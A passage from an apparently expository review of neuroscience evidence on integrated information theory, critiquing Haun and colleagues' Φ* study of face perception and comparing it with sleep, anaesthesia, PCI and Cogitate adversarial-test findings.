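Haun and colleagues selected channels by evoked Φ* and then found that Φ* worked best in those channels, which could be circular. They raise this problem and report that the AUC for Φ* was correlated with evoked Φ*. They also chose the time lag by evoked Φ*, which could not have helped entropy because its formula contains no lag.

The researchers first addressed the concern about selection by classifying percepts at every location in every patient, hundreds in each. Classification was at chance at most locations, whichever measure they used. They then grouped the scores by AUC range and counted how many in each range came from each of the three measures. If the measures were equally good, each would supply a third. Above an AUC of 0.6, most came from Φ*.

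This largely removes the worry about circularity, but it relies on the most extreme scores. If Φ* scores varied more from place to place, most of the very good and very bad scores would come from Φ*, even if it were no better on average. Neighbouring windows also share channels, so one well-placed pair of electrodes can produce several high scores.

The second check addresses that possibility better. The researchers selected channels again, this time choosing those where entropy or mutual information changed most after the stimulus, and Φ* still had the highest average AUC. They say this held for both the largest and the smallest evoked values, although they plot only the smallest. Overall accuracy was lower than before. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that channel selection explains why Φ* came first, but selection probably increased its advantage in the main analysis.

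### Twenty-two conditions from six people

The statistical test treated the 22 conditions as independent, although Patient 153 supplied six of them and Patient 156 supplied two. Conditions from one person share a brain, a set of electrodes and a level of attention, and two arrays recorded during the same task share the same trials. The 22 conditions therefore provide less evidence than conditions from 22 different people would.

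The analysis must also have counted several time windows from each condition. Three measures in 22 conditions give only 66 scores at any one moment, far too few for the test's 425 degrees of freedom. Seven windows per condition would account for the figure, but each window shared half its data with the next. Including the patient as a factor allows for some people having higher scores than others overall, but it does not make overlapping measurements independent.

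The p-values are therefore too small, and the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much. With one overall comparison per person, a simple sign test on six people could not give a p-value below about 0.03, even if Φ* did better in all six. It would have been better to shuffle the percept labels many times within each patient and count how often chance produced an equally large advantage. The ranking was consistent across tasks and selection methods, so it is reasonable to believe that Φ* did better in these recordings, but how far that extends to other people is much less certain.

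### Integration or less noise

Haun and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of Φ* over entropy and mutual information. One is that integration is what matters, and only Φ* isolates it. The other is that Φ* removes more noise. Mutual information excludes fluctuations that do not persist across the time lag, and Φ* also excludes those that persist only within separate parts.

These explanations support IIT to very different degrees, though Haun and colleagues do not treat them as rivals. Mutual information is the sum of Φ* and the information that survives cutting the group into parts. Suppose seeing a face raises Φ* by 0.1 nats, while the surviving information fluctuates by 0.5 nats for unrelated reasons. The increase would be easy to detect in Φ* but hard to detect in mutual information. Φ* would then work better because it excludes irrelevant variation, which could happen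 even if a person's experience did not have the structure of integrated information.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only the entropy or mutual information of each channel. Classification was very poor, and they conclude that interactions between channels are critical. The control does suggest that activity within single channels added little to this score. But that would be expected under either explanation, since fluctuations within single channels count as noise under the noise-reduction account. The control also compared patterns of four values with Φ*-patterns of 11.

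The study compared Φ* only with entropy and mutual information, so it cannot distinguish integrated information from lagged interaction in general. A stronger control would be a simpler measure of interaction, such as the correlation between one channel's past and another's present. If that measure matched the percept equally well, the partitions and the search for the weakest link would not be needed to explain the result.

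Simpler signals in the same part of the brain also vary with what people see. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from face-selective sites in the ventral visual cortex, where high-gamma activity, a fast component of the electrical signal, was stronger for faces that people reported seeing than for those they missed. Entropy calculated from the raw voltage is a poor measure of high-gamma activity, because slower and larger fluctuations usually dominate the voltage.

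### High Φ* that did not follow the percept

One reviewer asked what happened outside the areas that process faces. Haun and colleagues supplied patterns from Patient 153's lateral array, where evoked Φ* was highest over the supramarginal gyrus, a fold of the parietal lobe above the temporal lobe. The Φ* pattern there did not seem to reflect what she saw at all, and neither did entropy or mutual information. They offered to put examples like this in the paper if the reviewers thought them essential, but the detailed patterns appear only in the published correspondence, although the site remained in the group statistics.

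This result mattered beyond one electrode site. The researchers had reasoned that where a stimulus evokes integration, the pattern of integration should identify the content of the percept. In Patient 153, at least, strong evoked integration did not guarantee this. Of the 22 selected groups of channels, seven lay over the fusiform gyrus and five over the supramarginal gyrus, in three different patients.

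Haun and colleagues suggest that the supramarginal channels may lie outside the complex, which is the substrate of experience according to IIT. They call this a conjecture, because finding the complex by applying their method to all the channels would probably take millions of years of computing. The suggestion is consistent with the theory, but no independent evidence supports it, and, as with blindsight, it would protect IIT from a result that might otherwise count against it.

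Another explanation the theory allows is that the supramarginal channels may contribute to some part of experience unrelated to whether a face was visible, such as a sound in the room or the feeling of preparing to press a key. In that case, their pattern need not differ between seen and unseen faces. Testing this would require varying those other contents, which the three tasks did not do.

Under either explanation, the researchers could not predict from evoked Φ* alone which of the two sites in Patient 153 would follow her perception of faces. Earlier recordings and stimulation experiments were a much better guide, because they had already linked the fusiform gyrus to seeing faces.

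## How the study compares with other evidence on the theory

Haun and colleagues say that their procedure is not a direct test of IIT, because the electrodes were coarse and because they never identified the complex. According to the theory, integration among four channels can be part of an experience only if it belongs to a much larger pattern across several regions of cortex, and they did not measure that pattern. They found activity that follows what people see, but could not establish that it is part of the substrate of seeing.

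### The missing complex and two versions of the theory

IIT's proponents guess that the complex is in a posterior "hot zone" where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The fusiform gyrus fits this well enough. But the supramarginal gyrus is posterior too, so location alone doesn't explain why the patterns there did not follow what Patient 153 saw. The guess is also too imprecise to settle whether a particular patch of cortex belongs to the complex.

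How much this matters depends on whether IIT is taken in the strong or the weak form that Barrett and colleagues distinguish. Strong IIT identifies every experience, in any physical system, with the quantities the theory defines. Weak IIT is only the claim that measures of this kind help to explain consciousness in particular experimental settings, and it leaves open what consciousness is.

Haun and colleagues stated their hypothesis in the terms of strong IIT, as a match in structure between an experience and a pattern of integrated information. They observed a correlation at some sites in some patients, which is the sort of evidence weak IIT needs. Someone who accepts only weak IIT doesn't have to find the complex, and can treat the supramarginal gyrus as a place where the correlation fails. Strong IIT requires the complex to determine which patterns of integration are supposed to match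 an experience.

### Decoding the same patients' percepts without IIT

Baroni and colleagues analysed recordings from five of the same six patients without assuming anything about integrated information. They trained classifiers on the signals and looked for the places where a classifier could distinguish one percept from another.

Baroni and colleagues combined the flash-suppression task with the unmasked one to separate activity related to the percept from activity related to attention or preparing a report. A site's activity probably relates to faces if it differs between seen and unseen faces, and also between plainly visible faces and other plainly visible images. Activity in both the fusiform gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe, met both conditions. Only activity in the fusiform gyrus also differed between upright and inverted faces.

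The inverted faces are relevant to IIT because turning a face upside down leaves the eyes, nose and mouth in place but makes it much harder to see them as a single face, and the Φ*-pattern is meant to capture the binding of features into a whole. However, Haun and colleagues put upright and inverted faces into one category in their group analysis, so they did not test whether Φ*-patterns are better than entropy and mutual information at separating a face seen as a whole from the same features seen less coherently.

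Decoding of this kind is not evidence for or against IIT, but it provides a baseline for judging Φ*. A method that does not measure integration can decode what a patient sees from activity in the fusiform gyrus, so finding the percept there with Φ* does not by itself support the theory. Φ* would have to do better than ordinary measures. The two analyses agree about the fusiform gyrus, but this is not a replication because they share most of their patients.

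### Φ in sleep and anaesthesia

As a next step, Haun and colleagues proposed varying the level of consciousness while keeping the stimulus constant. They expected dreams to produce patterns similar to those of waking life, and dreamless sleep or deep anaesthesia to produce different patterns with much lower values.

In *Consciousness depends on integration between parietal cortex, striatum, and thalamus* (2021), Afrasiabi, Redinbaugh and colleagues, including Haun, used Φ* to study the level of consciousness. They recorded from macaques that were awake, asleep or anaesthetised, using electrodes in frontal cortex, parietal cortex and two structures deep in the brain, the striatum and the thalamus. They also stimulated the thalamus, which roused the anaesthetised animals while they were still receiving the anaesthetic.

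The stimulation is useful because it changes the animal's state while the drug stays the same, much like the constant-contrast comparison in the 2017 study. Afrasiabi and colleagues found that Φ* robustly followed the changes in consciousness, whereas measures of complexity did not. Parietal cortex, striatum and thalamus contributed more than frontal cortex to distinguishing the states. In a review, *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) add that Φ* was highest in the deep layers of parietal cortex and in the subcortical structures. The parietal result fits the view of IIT's proponents, but the contribution of the striatum and thalamus is less expected because the hot zone they propose is mainly cortical.

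Tsuchiya, senior author on the 2017 study, has worked on the same question in fruit flies. With Angus Leung and others, he classed each voltage as high or low relative to the channel's median and applied the formulas from the third version of IIT. Both Φ and the structure underlying it shrank under anaesthesia. Among these studies, the fly work is the most similar to the Φ*-pattern analysis, because it compared structures as well as single values.

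Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, reanalysed the recordings from 13 flies to look for the timescale of the complex. Under IIT, the right timescale is the one at which Φ is greatest. In a simulated network whose units affected each other after ten time steps, Φ peaked at ten steps. It had no such peak in the flies. When the researchers measured transitions across longer and longer gaps, Φ was highest at the shortest gap. When they averaged the voltages over longer and longer bins, Φ was highest for the longest bins. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ peaked at about 5 milliseconds, but only with the first method. The theory's rule therefore did not identify a clear timescale, even for pairs of channels in a fly.

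The most recent evidence comes from recordings of individual neurons. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) reanalysed data from the primary visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. Onoda tested whether Φ falls in non-REM sleep, when people often report no experience, and recovers in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common.

In the mice, Onoda treated the neurons in each of four cortical layers as one element, which counted as on during a time window if any of its neurons fired. The four elements have 16 possible combined states, and Onoda made a table of probabilities from how often each state followed another. Onoda then calculated Φ from this table with the formulas of the current version of IIT. The result is still a proxy by the standard of Barrett and colleagues, because nobody has shown that these pooled elements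 are the correct units under the theory.

With 50-millisecond windows, Φ in the mice was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness (p = 0.03). But neurons also fire less in non-REM sleep, which could have lowered Φ by itself. When Onoda removed spikes at random until the firing rates were equal, the difference was no longer significant. REM sleep was then the only sleep state with significantly lower Φ than wakefulness (p = 0.006), which fits poorly with IIT's prediction that dreaming preserves integration. A supporter of IIT might reply that primary visual cortex lies outside the complex, but then the original drop in non-REM sleep would not support the theory either.

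The rat data supported IIT somewhat better. After Onoda equalised the firing rates, Φ was still lower in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep (p = 0.004). The difference between non-REM sleep and wakefulness was marginal (p = 0.049) and would not survive correction for the three comparisons between states. These results are for windows of 240 to 280 milliseconds. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness. The findings seem mixed, though Onoda presents them as empirical support for IIT.

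All three teams studied the level of consciousness. None tested whether the pattern of integration follows what a person sees, so their work extends the use of Φ-type measures but does not replicate the 2017 result on the contents of consciousness.

### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

The best-known experiments inspired by IIT do not use Φ or Φ*. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a brief pulse from a magnetic coil held against the head and record the response with scalp electrodes. According to Barrett and colleagues, the response of a conscious person spreads widely and differs between electrodes. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the stimulated site and looks much the same at every electrode that picks it up.

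The perturbational complexity index (PCI) quantifies this difference by measuring how diverse the response is. A response scores high only if it reaches many areas, which suggests integration, and those areas respond in different ways, which suggests a large range of possible states. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Doctors also use it to assess whether patients with severe brain injuries are conscious.

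PCI is a better guide to cause and effect than Φ*, because shared input from an unrecorded area can raise Φ*. To measure PCI, the experimenter disturbs the brain with a magnetic pulse, and so knows where the disturbance began and can follow its effects. But PCI gives only one score for the whole state of the brain, so it cannot distinguish someone who sees a face from someone who sees a house.

The results are good evidence for weak IIT. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without some version of the theory, but they do not regard PCI as a strong test of IIT's more distinctive claims. Researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ only in small networks of logic gates, and no mathematical link exists for a realistic model of a whole brain. The findings are arguably just as compatible with global neuronal workspace theory, IIT's best-known rival. On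 that theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important.

### The adversarial test of two theories

The Cogitate Consortium tested IIT and global neuronal workspace theory where their predictions about the brain differ. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and what would count as passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

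The 2017 study had six participants, while Ferrante and colleagues report results from 256. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. They all looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each in plain view for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for rare targets.

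| IIT's prediction | Main findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior cortex carries the contents best, and adding prefrontal signals does not improve decoding | With electrodes inside the skull, a decoder told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from posterior cortex and about 70% from prefrontal cortex. Adding prefrontal signals did not help. | Passed |
| Posterior activity and information last as long as the experience | 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked the duration of the image. Information about category lasted, but information about the orientation of a face faded after 0.5 seconds. | Passed, with reservations |
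| Early visual areas and areas selective for faces or objects stay synchronised throughout the experience | Synchrony was brief, at low frequencies, and mostly due to the initial response to the image. | Failed |

The failure on synchrony is more informative than the two passes. Several other theories also place the contents of visual experience in posterior cortex, so passing those tests does little to favour IIT over them. Decoding was also not a critical test, because IIT concerns the information a system has for itself rather than what an outsider can extract from it. The synchrony prediction is more distinctive because it comes from IIT's claim that the connections within a network help to determine what a person experiences.

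Global neuronal workspace theory did no better. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappears, as the brain updates the contents of consciousness, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. Prefrontal cortex also carried little or no information about the identity or orientation of what people saw.

Tononi, Boly and Christof Koch, who all support IIT, are among the paper's authors, and the supporters of each theory give their own interpretation in its supplement. IIT can reasonably be defended on synchrony, and the consortium concedes part of this defence. Only 12 of the electrodes in the connectivity analysis were over the early visual areas, compared with 472 over prefrontal cortex. MEG covered the early visual areas in many more people and did not find the sustained synchrony either, but noise easily disturbs measurements of timing from outside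 the head. In their overview later in 2025, Tononi and Boly still say that IIT explains why consciousness depends on some parts of the brain and not others.

Another possible defence, which would weaken the theory more, is that Ferrante and colleagues did not calculate Φ. They tested a proposal about where and how the brain implements the theory, and they acknowledge that theorists could revise that proposal and keep the mathematics. Strong IIT could therefore survive almost any result of this kind, but it also could not have claimed much credit if every prediction had succeeded. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, concludes more generally that the main difficulty lies in the measurements, since different theories make overlapping predictions about the same areas of cortex.

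The Cogitate consortium's test and the 2017 study have nearly opposite strengths. The consortium used large samples, fixed its predictions in advance and, for MRI and MEG, tuned its analysis on a separate set of participants. But every image was clearly visible, so what people saw changed only when the image did. Ferrante and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a failed prediction is harder to excuse when the experience is vivid and the signal strong. The 2017 study was small and exploratory, but in its best comparison, what people saw varied while the contrast of the image stayed the same.

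The results of Haun and colleagues and the Cogitate researchers are compatible. Haun and colleagues measured integration among neighbouring channels over a few milliseconds, and had no electrodes over primary visual cortex. The Cogitate researchers looked for lasting synchrony between that region and areas further along the visual pathway. Local integration could track a percept even without the wider synchrony, although strong IIT would still need the local pattern to be part of something larger. A related collaboration may be able to look more closely by studying mice and non-human primates, in which researchers can record single neurons much more freely than in people. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, describes the collaboration's tests of both theories.

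### Deriving the experience of space from a network

In 2019 Haun and Tononi started with a kind of network and worked out what experience it should have if IIT is true, whereas the 2017 study started with brain recordings and tested whether the patterns in them matched what people perceived. The 2019 work dealt with the feeling of extended space, which is present even when someone looks at an empty sky.

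As a simplified, one-dimensional example, suppose four units, A, B, C and D, stand in a row, and each exchanges signals only with its immediate neighbours. There are 11 subsets of two or more units, as with the four channels of a Φ*-pattern. Six are unbroken stretches of the row: AB, BC, CD, ABC, BCD and ABCD. Any cut through one of these severs a connection and loses information. The other five have a gap. AC, for example, can be divided into A and C without severing a connection, so it contributes nothing as a whole.

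The surviving subsets relate to one another like stretches of a line. AB and BC overlap, AB and CD do not, and ABC contains both AB and BC. Haun and Tononi's network is a two-dimensional grid, so its unbroken subsets correspond to patches of a surface. Barrett and colleagues explain that these patches overlap in the same way as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field. On this account, the experience of space is this structure of overlapping patches.

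The argument avoids the main obstacle to measuring Φ, because in such a simple network it is enough to know which subsets can be separated without loss. It also goes further than the 2017 study by explaining why a particular structure should feel spatial. Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement and say no other major theory has a comparable account. Tononi and Boly add that the argument leads to predictions about the anatomy of the brain areas responsible.

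The argument concerns idealised networks, whose units have no internal parts and all change state at the same time. Its conclusion depends on the identity between structure and experience that strong IIT asserts, so it is not independent evidence for that identity. It also implies, oddly, that a grid of inactive logic gates would experience empty space. Barrett and colleagues consider this tolerable because the experience would be minimal and would never change. Others may take it as a reason to reject strong IIT.

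No such derivation existed for faces in 2017. Tononi and Boly still describe the account of objects as ongoing work. That account has to explain how a general concept such as "face" is bound to a particular arrangement of features. Haun and colleagues could therefore predict that seeing different faces should produce similar patterns, but not what those patterns should look like, such as whether they should peak at ACD.
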